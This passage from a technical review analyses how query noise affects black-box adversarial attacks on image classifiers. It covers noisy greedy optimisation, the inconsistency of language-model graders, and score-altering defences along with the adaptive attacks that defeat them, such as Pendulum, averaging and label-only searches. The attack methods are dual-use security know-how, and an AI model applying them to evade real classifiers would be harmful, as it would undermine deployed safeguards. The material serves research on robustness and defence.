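If the noise is fresh, averaging $n$ readings of each candidate divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. To bring the error down to 5%, the average difference must lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so

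$$n = 2 \times 1.645^2 \times \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 5.41\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The number of repeats therefore grows with the square of the noise divided by the gap. The table uses noise of 0.05 throughout.

| True gap | Error with one query each | Queries per candidate for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 39% | 34 |
| 0.01 | 44% | 136 |
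| 0.005 | 47% | 542 |

This rule favours large changes. If the score is roughly linear, doubling the step length doubles the gap and cuts the number of repeats needed to a quarter.

### Correct steps or more steps

A search can succeed even if some of its comparisons are wrong. In the earlier SimBA example, the margin started at 0.9 and each useful step lowered it by 0.003. Suppose that every direction lowers the margin by 0.003 with one sign and raises it by 0.003 with the other. The searcher queries both signs and keeps the one with the lower reading. Without noise, it takes 300 steps and 600 queries to bring the margin to zero. With noise of 0.05, the average results depend on how many times the searcher repeats each query.

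| Queries per sign | Right sign chosen | Steps | Total queries | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 4,400 | 8,900 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 61% | 1,400 | 28,000 | 7.5 |
| 376 | 95% | 330 | 250,000 | 3.7 |

Never repeating a query uses the fewest queries in total, because choosing the right sign only slightly more often than the wrong one still makes progress over thousands of steps. But the wrong steps also change the picture, so the perturbation ends up more than three times as large. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the search would run out of directions before it succeeded, since there are only 3,072. A searcher therefore has to repeat queries if the perturbation limit is tight, but can mostly ignore the noise if it is loose.

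Random labels also make it harder to tell when a search has succeeded. If a model returns a random wrong label 5% of the time, a search that stops at the first wrong label will stop after about 20 queries on average, even if it hasn't found an adversarial input. Repeating the last query solves this with few extra queries if the errors are independent, because the chance of three wrong labels in a row on a picture the model normally gets right is 1 in 8,000.

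### The best reading is usually too good

When a search compares many candidates, the one with the highest measured score tends to be one whose score was raised by random error. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have the same true score, and the measurements have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 1,000 Gaussian errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the winner's measured score is on average about 0.16 above its true score.

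This selection error can stall a search if the searcher stores the winning candidate's noisy score as the score to beat. A later candidate that is truly 0.01 better then needs an error of at least about 0.15 in its favor, which happens about once in 850 tries. Even a candidate that is truly 0.10 better would fail the comparison nine times out of ten. The search seems to have reached a local optimum, even though it keeps finding better candidates and rejecting most of them.

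When the candidates do differ, picking the one with the highest reading helps less than it appears to. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest reading will be about 0.165 above average, but the chosen candidate's true score will be only about 0.006 above average. The best candidate's true score is about 0.032 above average.

If the noise is drawn anew on each query, the searcher can query the highest-scoring candidate again and store the new score, which isn't biased upward. If the noise is fixed for each input, a second query returns the same score. Noise can also mislead lazy greedy, because an element that scores too low by chance stays far down its list and may never be tested again.

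### How noise can ruin greedy selection

In the examples so far, noise makes a search slower, but Hassidim and Singer (2016) showed in *Submodular Optimization under Noise* that it can also remove a greedy method's guarantee. They studied choosing $k$ of $n$ elements when the score is submodular and adding an element never lowers it. Without noise, greedy insertion reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

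In their noise model, the reading for a set $A$ is

$$\tilde F(A) = \xi_A F(A),$$

where $\xi_A$ is a random multiplier, drawn independently for each set. The noise is fixed, so querying the same set again returns the same reading. They state that under uniform, Gaussian or exponential noise, ordinary greedy selection cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the best score as $n$ grows. This holds even for additive scores, where each element has a fixed value and a set's score is the sum.

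Their example has $\sqrt n$ good elements worth $n^{1/4}$ each and poor elements worth 1 each, and the searcher may choose $\sqrt n$ elements. With $n = 10{,}000$, there are 100 good elements worth 10 each and 9,900 poor ones. Suppose the multipliers are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the searcher has already chosen 20 good elements, for a score of 200. Adding another good element gives 210 and adding a poor one gives 201, but the noise on either reading has a standard deviation of about 20. The highest of the 9,900 readings for poor elements is typically about 278, while the highest of the 80 for good elements is about 261, so the searcher picks a poor element more than nine times out of ten. After 100 choices, the total is roughly a quarter of the possible 1,000.

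The noise harms the search so much here because it is proportional to the whole score, while each gain stays the same size. Poor elements also far outnumber good ones, so there are more chances for one of them to score too high by luck.

Hassidim and Singer's proof sketch uses uniform noise, but this example does not work with uniform noise. Because the noise is bounded, the readings of poor elements have a maximum, which the readings of good elements can exceed. With $n$ equal to 100 million and multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1, greedy selection fails after about 464 good choices, according to the sketch. But at that point about 110 of the remaining good elements would have readings above the maximum for poor elements, so the searcher would still choose a good one. The example does support the theorem when the noise is Gaussian, because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

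### Sampling until the answer is clear

If each query draws fresh noise, the searcher can repeat queries only where needed. Chen, Xing and Crawford (2023), in *A Threshold Greedy Algorithm for Noisy Submodular Maximization*, check whether an element's gain is above a threshold $w$ instead of looking for the element with the largest gain. Their procedure, Confident Sample, measures one gain repeatedly and tracks an interval that almost certainly contains the true value. It stops when the interval lies on one side of the threshold, give or take a tolerance $\tau$.

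For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a true gain $\mu$ and a failure probability $\eta$, the number of readings is at most the smaller of

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\ln\frac{4}{\eta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8\sigma^2}{\phi^2}\ln\!\left(\frac{16\sigma^2}{\phi^2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\eta}}\right), \qquad \phi = \frac{\tau + |w-\mu|}{2}.$$

With noise of 0.05, a tolerance of 0.005 and a 5% chance of failure, a candidate whose gain is right at the threshold can take 876 readings. One whose gain is 0.1 away takes at most 33, and one 0.2 away takes about 6. Most candidates in a search are usually far from the threshold, so varying the number of readings this way takes far fewer in total than measuring every candidate to the same precision.

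The full method begins with a threshold near the largest single gain. It goes through all the elements, adds any that pass, lowers the threshold by a fixed percentage and repeats. If the score is submodular and additions never lower it, the chosen set $A$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$F(A) \ge (1 - 1/e - \alpha)\,F(C) - 2k\tau,$$

where $C$ is the best set of $k$ elements and $\alpha$ is the percentage by which the threshold falls, written as a fraction. Chen and colleagues also give a version for scores that additions can lower, with no limit on the number of elements. That is closer to the image searches, and its guarantee is about one third.

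With 50 elements and a tolerance of 0.005, the last term in the formula is 0.5, half the range of a probability. Reducing it to 0.05 requires a tolerance of 0.0005, which raises the worst case from 876 readings per test to about 88,000.

### Why repeats fail against fixed noise

Chen and colleagues note that their approach does not apply to fixed noise, since it depends on taking repeated samples. Suppose the noise of 0.05 consists of a fixed part of 0.03 and a fresh part of 0.04 (the squares add up). Averaging $n$ readings leaves a variance of

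$$0.03^2 + \frac{0.04^2}{n},$$

which never falls below $0.03^2$. For a gap of 0.01, even unlimited repeats leave a 41% chance of preferring the worse candidate, down from 44% with a single query.

Hassidim and Singer avoid this problem by averaging over different sets. The searcher sets aside a small group of elements $H$, then judges a set $A$ by combining it with each subset of $H$ and averaging the readings. Every combination is a different set with its own error, so the errors tend to cancel. If $H$ has ten elements, it has 1,024 subsets, and averaging over them cuts the noise by a factor of 32. The average measures something slightly different from the original score, but diminishing returns limit the difference. This method recovers a guarantee arbitrarily close to $1-1/e$ for choosing three or more elements, provided $n$ is large enough.

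Bhawalkar, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to many kinds of search at once in *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise*. They choose $H$ at random, average the scores over random subsets of a fixed size, and pass the averages to an existing algorithm as if they were exact scores. This works with any algorithm whose result gets only slightly worse when its scores are slightly wrong. When adding an element can lower the score and the number of elements is unlimited, the method guarantees nearly half the best possible score, about what the best efficient method guarantees without noise. They assume that the multipliers average 1, are independent across sets and rarely take extreme values.

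The guarantee requires many queries. Their number grows roughly as $rn^6/\epsilon^2$ when choosing $r$ of $n$ elements to within a relative error of $\epsilon$. Moon and colleagues' image search has 192 blocks, so $n^6$ alone is about 50 trillion.

Bhawalkar and colleagues used far fewer queries in a simulation with 50 elements and multipliers with a standard deviation of about 0.32. A standard greedy method reached 94.4% of the best score with exact readings and 60.1% with noisy ones, while random sets of 25 elements reached 55.0%. Averaging each reading over 50 sets raised the greedy method's result to 67.4%. Averaging over 200 sets raised it to 73.5%, which recovered less than half of the loss caused by noise and took 200 times as many queries.

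### Do these guarantees cover neural networks?

All these guarantees assume that the true score is submodular, and a neural network's score is not. Its departures from diminishing returns do not change when a query is repeated, and they follow a pattern determined by the network. They can't safely be treated as extra noise, because they may not cancel when the searcher averages over different sets.

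Hassidim and Singer give an example of how much harm a patterned error can do. A searcher chooses $k$ sets, and the true score is the number of items they cover. Every set in one family covers the same two items, and each set in a second family covers one item of its own. Choosing one set from the first family and the rest from the second covers $k+1$ items. The measured score is exact with two exceptions. Any collection from the first family alone has a measured score slightly above 2, and adding one set from the second family gives a measured score of 2 when the true score is 3. A greedy searcher therefore chooses only from the first family and covers two items, however large $k$ is.

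They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. If the errors can follow any pattern, guaranteeing a constant fraction of the maximum takes an exponential number of queries, even when every reading is within a small percentage of a submodular score. Bhawalkar and colleagues cite a result by Thibaut Horel and Yaron Singer that errors of around $1/\sqrt n$ are enough to cause this, which is about 7% for $n = 192$ blocks.

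Moon and colleagues also cite Flavio Chierichetti and colleagues, who showed that if a score on $n$ blocks violates diminishing returns by at most $\epsilon$, some submodular score lies within about $\epsilon n^2$ of it. With 192 blocks and violations of 0.001, this bound is about 37, which is too large to be useful for a probability between 0 and 1. Moon and colleagues' own correction for nearly submodular scores grows just as fast.

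The noise model also fits a classifier poorly. Errors in a probability need not grow in proportion to the score, and two nearly identical pictures probably have similar fixed errors. A version of Hassidim and Singer's method allows for some of this, because it still works when sets that differ in only a few elements share errors. But its guarantee would still need a submodular score.

Confident Sample and the formula for repeats don't require submodularity. A searcher can use them to compare two pictures on any classifier, as long as the noise in the score is limited in size and drawn anew for each query. They don't show how close the final picture is to the best one.

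### Labels that change at random

Noise is especially harmful to label-only searches such as HopSkipJump, because one wrong label can send a binary search for the boundary to the wrong part of the line. If each of ten replies independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump to random labels as PopSkipJump. The method assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two pictures. The searcher estimates the curve's centre, its steepness and the noise level, each time querying the point whose label should reveal most about them. The searcher then uses these estimates to calculate how many random changes to try to find which way the boundary faces.

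For a sharp boundary where each label is wrong with probability $q$, their formula multiplies the number of changes needed by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2q)^2}.$$

Compared with error-free labels, a searcher that adds up many replies needs 1.23 times as many when 5% of the labels are wrong, 4 times as many at 25% and 100 times as many at 45%. Occasional wrong labels therefore require relatively few extra queries in this kind of search, although a single one can ruin a binary search.

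The test used 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, with some labels replaced by random wrong ones. The table gives the median distance from the original picture, as a multiple of PopSkipJump's noise-free distance, followed by the median number of queries.

| Search | No random labels | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.00, 14,270 | 1.05, 17,856 | 1.08, 17,931 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.02, 12,844 | 3.60, 13,333 | 6.12, 13,108 |
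| HopSkipJump, majority of three | 0.98, 38,532 | 1.25, 42,009 | 2.20, 40,813 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.77, 27,560 | 25.97, 27,561 | 26.40, 27,551 |

PopSkipJump needed about a quarter more queries to handle the noise. Taking the majority of three labels tripled HopSkipJump's queries and still gave worse results. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 0.7% of the time. Over the roughly 14,000 majority votes in one of these searches, that would be about 100 wrong answers, and some could occur during a binary search. For Boundary Attack, a majority of three made almost no difference.

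Other kinds of randomness can require far more queries. If a classifier samples its label from its predicted probabilities, the label is least predictable near the decision boundary, where label-only searches make most of their queries. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump could need a million queries for one image.

Part of PopSkipJump's advantage comes from larger test changes. On CIFAR-10, its changes were about 1,700 times as large as HopSkipJump's, relative to the distance from the original picture. Larger changes land further from the boundary, where labels are more predictable. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the same larger changes in the version of HopSkipJump that repeats queries, its results improved dramatically, but PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. They also found that HopSkipJump's results without noise hardly depended on how many changes it tried per round, and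 suggested that their formula for this number may not be essential.

The reported distances slightly overstate how complete PopSkipJump's results are. Its final picture can lie just on the side of the boundary where the model still usually classifies it correctly, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the model's true probabilities to move each picture to the boundary before measuring. A searcher who can't see those probabilities would need more queries to check that the picture is usually misclassified.

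### Scores assigned by another model

A language model that grades another system's output can make fresh, fixed and biased errors at the same time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (*Rating Roulette*, 2025) asked three open models to grade the same texts three times with the same instructions. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By convention, 0.8 counts as good.

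Llama 3.1 scored 0.33, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63 and Qwen 3 scored 0.79 when judging whether a summary was faithful to its source. They scored 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively, when judging which of two conversations was better. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

The summaries also had human labels, so Haldar and Hockenmaier could test two remedies. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the two possible labels.

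| Grading model | Single run | Majority of three | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated grades helped a little, as expected when the errors vary from one grade to the next. Turning off sampling made the grades repeatable but no more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that turning it off hurts performance, but the drop was no larger than the normal variation between runs. The bigger problem for a search is that the remaining errors are fixed, so repeating a query no longer helps.

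*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similar inconsistency in ratings of single answers. When each answer was rated ten times, at least one in five ratings differed from the most common one, and ties between different answers were widespread. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the size of the gap between neighbouring models in its ranking. Such averages can separate strong models from weak ones, but a search has to compare individual outputs that may be almost the same.

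In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) tested using grades to guide revisions in an ordinary improvement task, not an adversarial search. A model converted a picture of a table into web code and revised it seven times, while a grading model scored each version from 0 to 100. Kim could check every grade against a score from 0 to 1 for the version's similarity to the correct table.

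Even with the grading model's temperature set to 0, which should nearly eliminate random sampling, three repeated grades were identical only 68.6% of the time. Kim suggests that the service may have run the model on different systems but could not confirm it. Ties were a bigger problem, because a search cannot use equal grades to tell which output is better. On a set of financial tables, 49.1% of pairs of different outputs received equal grades, as did 42.2% of the pairs whose true similarity scores differed by at least 0.05.

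Choosing the version with the highest grade worked no better than chance on these tables. With ties broken at random, the chosen version scored 0.0138 below the first attempt on average, while a randomly chosen version scored 0.0143 below. The best version of each table scored 0.0186 above the first attempt on average, so there were better versions to choose. On a more varied set of documents, the same rule gained 0.0056 out of a possible 0.0260.

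A searcher can try to guard against scores that are high by chance by accepting a revision only if its grade is higher by some margin. Kim tested this on the stored results. On the financial tables, no margin gave a better result than the first attempt, and with margins of 60 points or more the search accepted no revisions at all. On the other documents, a margin of 20 points recovered 44.5% of the possible gain, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results.

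Some of the errors were clearly bias. The correct financial tables put section headings in an ordinary cell, but the grading model treated this as a mistake, and the revisions then merged the heading across the whole row. Repeating the grade or adding a margin cannot correct a preference like that. (It does not explain all of the decline, since the tables got worse by the same amount when Kim removed the grading model's comments.)

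Consistent grades are not necessarily accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures consistency by grading each answer three times, and accuracy by comparing the average grade with human ratings. A searcher can measure consistency by repeating a query a few times, but needs an independent measure of the right answer to find a fixed error or a bias.

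## Changing the returned scores as a defence

A search that compares scores works only if the model's owner reports them truthfully. Without retraining the model, an owner who alters the scores can make the searcher keep changes that hurt the attack and reject ones that help it. The main alternative is adversarial training, which takes several times as much computing as ordinary training and makes the model less accurate on unperturbed images. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites an accuracy drop of more than 10% on ImageNet.

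The owner can change the picture before the network processes it or the scores afterwards. Most methods that change the scores do so by changing the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, equals the margin in logarithms described earlier.

### Random noise on the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every picture before the network classifies it. Suppose the searcher wants to know whether moving a distance $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ lowers the score. With noise of size $\nu$, the two readings they compare are

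$$S(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(x+\nu v_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are new random patterns. The searcher keeps the change if the first reading is lower, even if only the noise made it so.

If the score is close to linear and the search direction is also Gaussian, the steepness of the score cancels out. The chance of a wrong decision is then

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\right).$$

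This is 4.5% when the noise is a tenth of the step size, 30% when they are equal and 39% when the noise is twice as large. Qin and colleagues also found that the ratio $\nu/\mu$ determines how well the defence works. Their bound on the number of queries for gradient estimation grows with the square of $\nu/\mu + 0.71$. Fu and colleagues object that this is an upper bound, while a defender needs a lower bound.

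The searcher can respond by taking larger steps. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested a little noise against eight query-based attacks and reported that it could neutralise most such attacks. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated how well small noise works because it ignored larger steps. When the noise and the step size were both 0.01, NES almost never failed. But larger steps make the search less accurate. On ImageNet, increasing NES's step size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

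Adding noise also causes errors on ordinary pictures, which limits how much the owner can use. Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet-50 classified correctly, using Square Attack with a per-pixel limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Without a defence, the network classified 1.6% of the pictures correctly after the attack. Noise of 0.01 raised this to 46.4%, but made the network misclassify 2.6% of the pictures even without an attack. Noise of 0.02 raised the two figures to 53.3% and 4.2%. Qin and colleagues reduce these errors by briefly training the network on noisy pictures first.

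### Random scaling of the logits

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a random positive number $m$, drawn anew for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label never changes and the model loses no accuracy. For any two classes, the ratio of the reported probabilities is the true ratio raised to the power $m$:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

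If the true probabilities are 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the reported probability of cat is 0.52 when $m$ is 0.5, 0.91 when it is 2 and 0.998 when it is 5.

This can stall a search that stores its best reading. Suppose $m$ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1,000, and the current picture got $m=5$. A candidate whose true logit margin is 10% smaller beats the stored reading only if its own $m$ is below 5.56, which happens about once in 200 queries. A candidate whose true margin is 50% larger would also beat the stored reading if its $m$ were 3.

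The table shows success rates from the paper for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a per-pixel limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. "Output noise" is a 2022 method by Aithal and Li that adds random noise to the logits.

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.78 | 96.3% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.44 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
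| Output noise | 0.44 | 87.4% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 43.1% | 17.9% |

These figures come from 1,000 pictures. In the paper's repeat of the Square Attack test on all 10,000 test pictures, the success rates against logit scaling were about ten points higher, at 69.3% for the narrow range and 53.0% for the wide one. On ImageNet, the wide range reduced Square Attack's success rate against a ResNet-50 from 100% to 48.5%.

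The successful searches on ImageNet took only 14 queries on average, so nearly all searches either succeeded early or failed. In another test, raising the budget from 1,000 queries to 10,000 increased the success rate against the wide range only from 44.5% to 46.2%. The paper takes this as evidence of genuine robustness. But searches that stalled because of one misleadingly low score would produce the same pattern, and querying the current picture again would often allow them to continue.

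### Averaging out the randomness

A searcher who knows the replies are random can query each candidate several times and average the results. Qin and colleagues concluded that averaging has limited effect against input noise, but the tests in *Random Logit Scaling* are less favourable to this defence. The table gives Square Attack's success rates against the same ResNet-18, by the number of queries per candidate.

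| Defence | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

The first two columns come from 2,000 pictures with at most 1,000 steps each, and the last two from a separate test on 1,000 pictures. Averaging helped against every defence. The decline against input noise at 100 queries per candidate is probably due to the budget, since 10,000 queries then allow only 100 steps. Logit scaling was the most effective defence, but the best averaging search still succeeded on about three-quarters of the pictures. The paper acknowledges that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

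A searcher could also counter logit scaling without averaging, because all the logits share the same multiplier $m$, which cancels when one gap between logits is divided by another. In the cat example, the cat's logit is 1.25 above the dog's and 1.95 above the fox's. The first gap divided by the second is 0.64, and it stays 0.64 when both gaps are multiplied by 5. This ratio reaches zero exactly where the label changes, so a searcher could use it as a score without repeating any queries. It is an imperfect replacement for the margin because it also falls when the third class becomes less likely. The paper assumes that the service returns the scaled logits, but its adaptive tests only average replies.

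### Making progress look like a step back

Chen and colleagues' defence, known as AAA, uses no randomness. It divides the possible logit margins into intervals of width $\tau$ and reverses the order within each one. For a true margin $M$, the reported margin in the simplest version is

$$2a - M, \qquad a = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{M}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau,$$

where $a$ is the middle of the interval and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

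With $\tau = 6$, a picture with a true margin of 5 has a reported margin of 1. The searcher rejects a better candidate with a true margin of 4, because its reported margin is 2, and accepts a worse one with a true margin of 5.5, because its reported margin is 0.5. The search therefore drifts towards the top of the interval, where the reported margin is close to zero but the label is still far from changing. It can escape only through a single change large enough to cross the whole interval.

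Chen and colleagues report that a WideResNet-28 with their defence kept 80.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack, with a per-pixel limit of 8 out of 255 and 2,500 queries. The best earlier defence, adversarial training, kept 67.44%.

But a searcher who suspects the reversal can keep the changes that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported margin rises in some ranges and falls in others as the true margin falls, so neither always lowering nor always raising the reported margin works.

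Alternating between the two does work. *Random Logit Scaling* calls this the Pendulum attack. The searcher lowers the reported margin until several proposals in a row fail, then raises it until several more fail, and repeats. Against AAA-sine on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, switching after ten failures increased Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful searches took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115, so the defence still made them much slower.

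### Two dashed lines

Fu and colleagues, who tested a similar reversing search, designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to mislead the searcher in both directions. DLD also divides the margins into intervals of width $\tau$, but splits each interval into narrow stripes that alternate between two rules. If $b$ is the bottom of the interval, the reported margin is

$$b + h\tau + (1-h)(M-b) \quad \text{or} \quad b + h\tau - h(M-b).$$

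Under the first rule, a better picture gets a lower reported margin, and under the second it gets a higher one. The experiments used $\tau = 6$, $h = 0.3$ and stripes 0.12 wide, which gives these values:

| True margin | Rule | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | First | 5.37 |
| 5.0 | Second | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | First | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | Second | 0.60 |

A searcher who starts at 5.1 and finds the picture at 5.0 accepts it, because the reported margin falls from 5.37 to 0.30. The searcher then rejects the pictures at 4.9 and 4.0 because both look worse. Looking for higher reported margins instead also misleads the searcher, because a picture that follows the first rule gets a higher reported margin only by getting worse.

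Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary search with unlimited queries succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$$

against a version that picks the first rule at random with probability $p$. Here $\epsilon$ is a limit on how much one step can change the true margin, and the margin must start at $\tau$ or above. With $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 6$, the bound is 1 in 2,048 if $\epsilon$ is 0.5, but 1 in 4 if $\epsilon$ is 2. The theorem therefore says little about searches that take large steps, as Square Attack does at the start.

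Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack with four rules for accepting a change. The standard rule keeps only improvements. Random exploration also accepts worse candidates with a fixed probability, and simulated annealing does so with a probability that shrinks over time. The fourth rule alternates between lowering and raising the margin. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the WideResNet-50 still classified correctly after 2,500 queries.

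| Rule | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA, reversed | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Random exploration | 36.4 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Alternating | 5.9 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |

DLD's worst result was 60.9%, well above the worst results for the other defences. On MaxViT-T, a newer network that was harder to fool, DLD's worst result was 81.4%, compared with 40.6% for the reversed version of AAA.

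Simulated annealing left 58.1% of pictures correctly classified even with no defence, so DLD added less than three percentage points. The searcher escaped most of DLD's effect but lost most of Square Attack's power by accepting so many bad changes. A rule that escapes the traps while keeping more of that power could do much better against DLD. Fu and colleagues describe DLD's worst result as the equilibrium of a game between attacker and defender, but that holds only for the four rules they tried.

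### Choosing scores with a misleading slope

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which tries to mislead the searcher about the direction in which to change the picture. The owner has the model's weights, and so can calculate the true gradient of the margin. For each query, the owner looks for probabilities whose apparent gradient points as far away from the true one as possible:

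$$\text{minimise } \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla \tilde f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c |p_c - \tilde p_c| \le \xi.$$

Here $f$ is the true margin between the top two probabilities, $\tilde f$ is the reported one, and $\xi$ limits the total change to the probabilities. The experiments use $\xi = 0.5$. For ImageNet, the owner adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. If the top class changes, a final correction restores it.

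This is hard to solve exactly because a gradient depends on the scores returned for neighbouring images as well as for the current one. The method instead assumes that the reported logits change with the image in the same way as the true logits.

For very small steps in random directions, the chance that the true and reported margins move in opposite directions is $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients in radians. Opposite gradients would make every decision wrong, and gradients at right angles would make half of them wrong. The angles in the experiments were smaller. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, they averaged about 25 to 28 degrees, which would make about 15% of decisions wrong. On ten ImageNet pictures, many were near 50 degrees, which would make 28% wrong. (The paper proves a lower bound on the error rate for larger steps, but it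 subtracts a correction that grows with the step size and the number of values in the picture.)

With a budget of 1,000 queries, attacks succeeded least often against GCD in most of the CIFAR-10 tests. Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of pictures with GCD, compared with 99.4% without a defence, 47.3% with logit scaling and 43.4% with AAA-sine. GCD reduced SignHunter's success rate from 99.0% to 14.5%. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, however, AAA-sine did better than GCD against both attacks. Square Attack succeeded on 26.7% of ImageNet pictures with AAA-sine and 33.8% with GCD.

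The measured angles do not seem large enough to explain these results. A search that gets 85% of its decisions right should progress more slowly but keep going. Yet the successful Square Attack searches on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average, and more than two-thirds of the searches never succeeded. One possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that the reported scores jump between similar pictures, so one low reading stalls the search, as it can with logit scaling.

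The paper's adaptive tests on ViT-B/16 used averaging and the Pendulum attack, both designed against other defences. Averaging succeeded on 24.0% of pictures and Pendulum on 30.1%. The paper treats 30.1% as GCD's worst case, but the ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.8%. Averaging only wastes queries against GCD, which always returns the same output for the same picture. AAA-sine also looked strong until researchers designed a search specifically for it, and these tests do not show how GCD would fare against a search designed for GCD.

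### The labels stay the same

Logit scaling, AAA, DLD and GCD all leave the top class unchanged, so a searcher who uses only the labels gets the same labels as from an undefended model. Fu and colleagues say that DLD neither helps nor harms against such a search, and *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges the same limitation. At most, these defences can make the searcher switch to using only labels, which usually takes many more queries.

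The number of extra queries may be modest for small pictures. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded on 60.5% of pictures in Park and colleagues' label-only tests, about twice the 30.7% for Square Attack when it used GCD's scores. The comparison is rough because the two tests set different limits on the perturbation, but a searcher may do better by ignoring misleading scores.

Attackers can also get around the defence by using surrogate models. Cai and colleagues' untargeted searches with 20 surrogates usually succeeded with the first picture, before the target's scores could affect the search. Chen and colleagues did not focus on searches with surrogates, because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to have the model's training data.

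Input noise is different because it can change the label, so it also hinders label-only searches.

### Harder to find, but still there

If a defence never changes a label, every adversarial input for the original model also works against the defended model, however it was found. Someone who obtains the weights can calculate one directly. Chen and colleagues state that AAA does not improve the model's robustness in the worst case.

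Doubling the per-pixel perturbation limit from 0.05 to 0.1 raised Square Attack's success rate against logit scaling on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 59.9% to 93.8% for the narrow range, and from 43.1% to 85.5% for the wide one. The larger limit allowed more adversarial inputs, so the search often found one before the misleading scores hindered it.

Adversarial training changes the network itself so that fewer pictures have an adversarial input within the limit. An owner can combine it with changes to the returned scores. Qin and colleagues report that adding input noise to an adversarially trained network improved its accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1%.

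### The cost to people who use the confidences

A hospital might send a scan to a specialist whenever the model's confidence is below 90%. If the true confidence is 70%, logit scaling with $m = 5$ raises the reported confidence to 99.8%, so the hospital doesn't send the scan. *Random Logit Scaling* warns about medical uses, and about systems that use a small gap between the top two classes to detect unfamiliar inputs.

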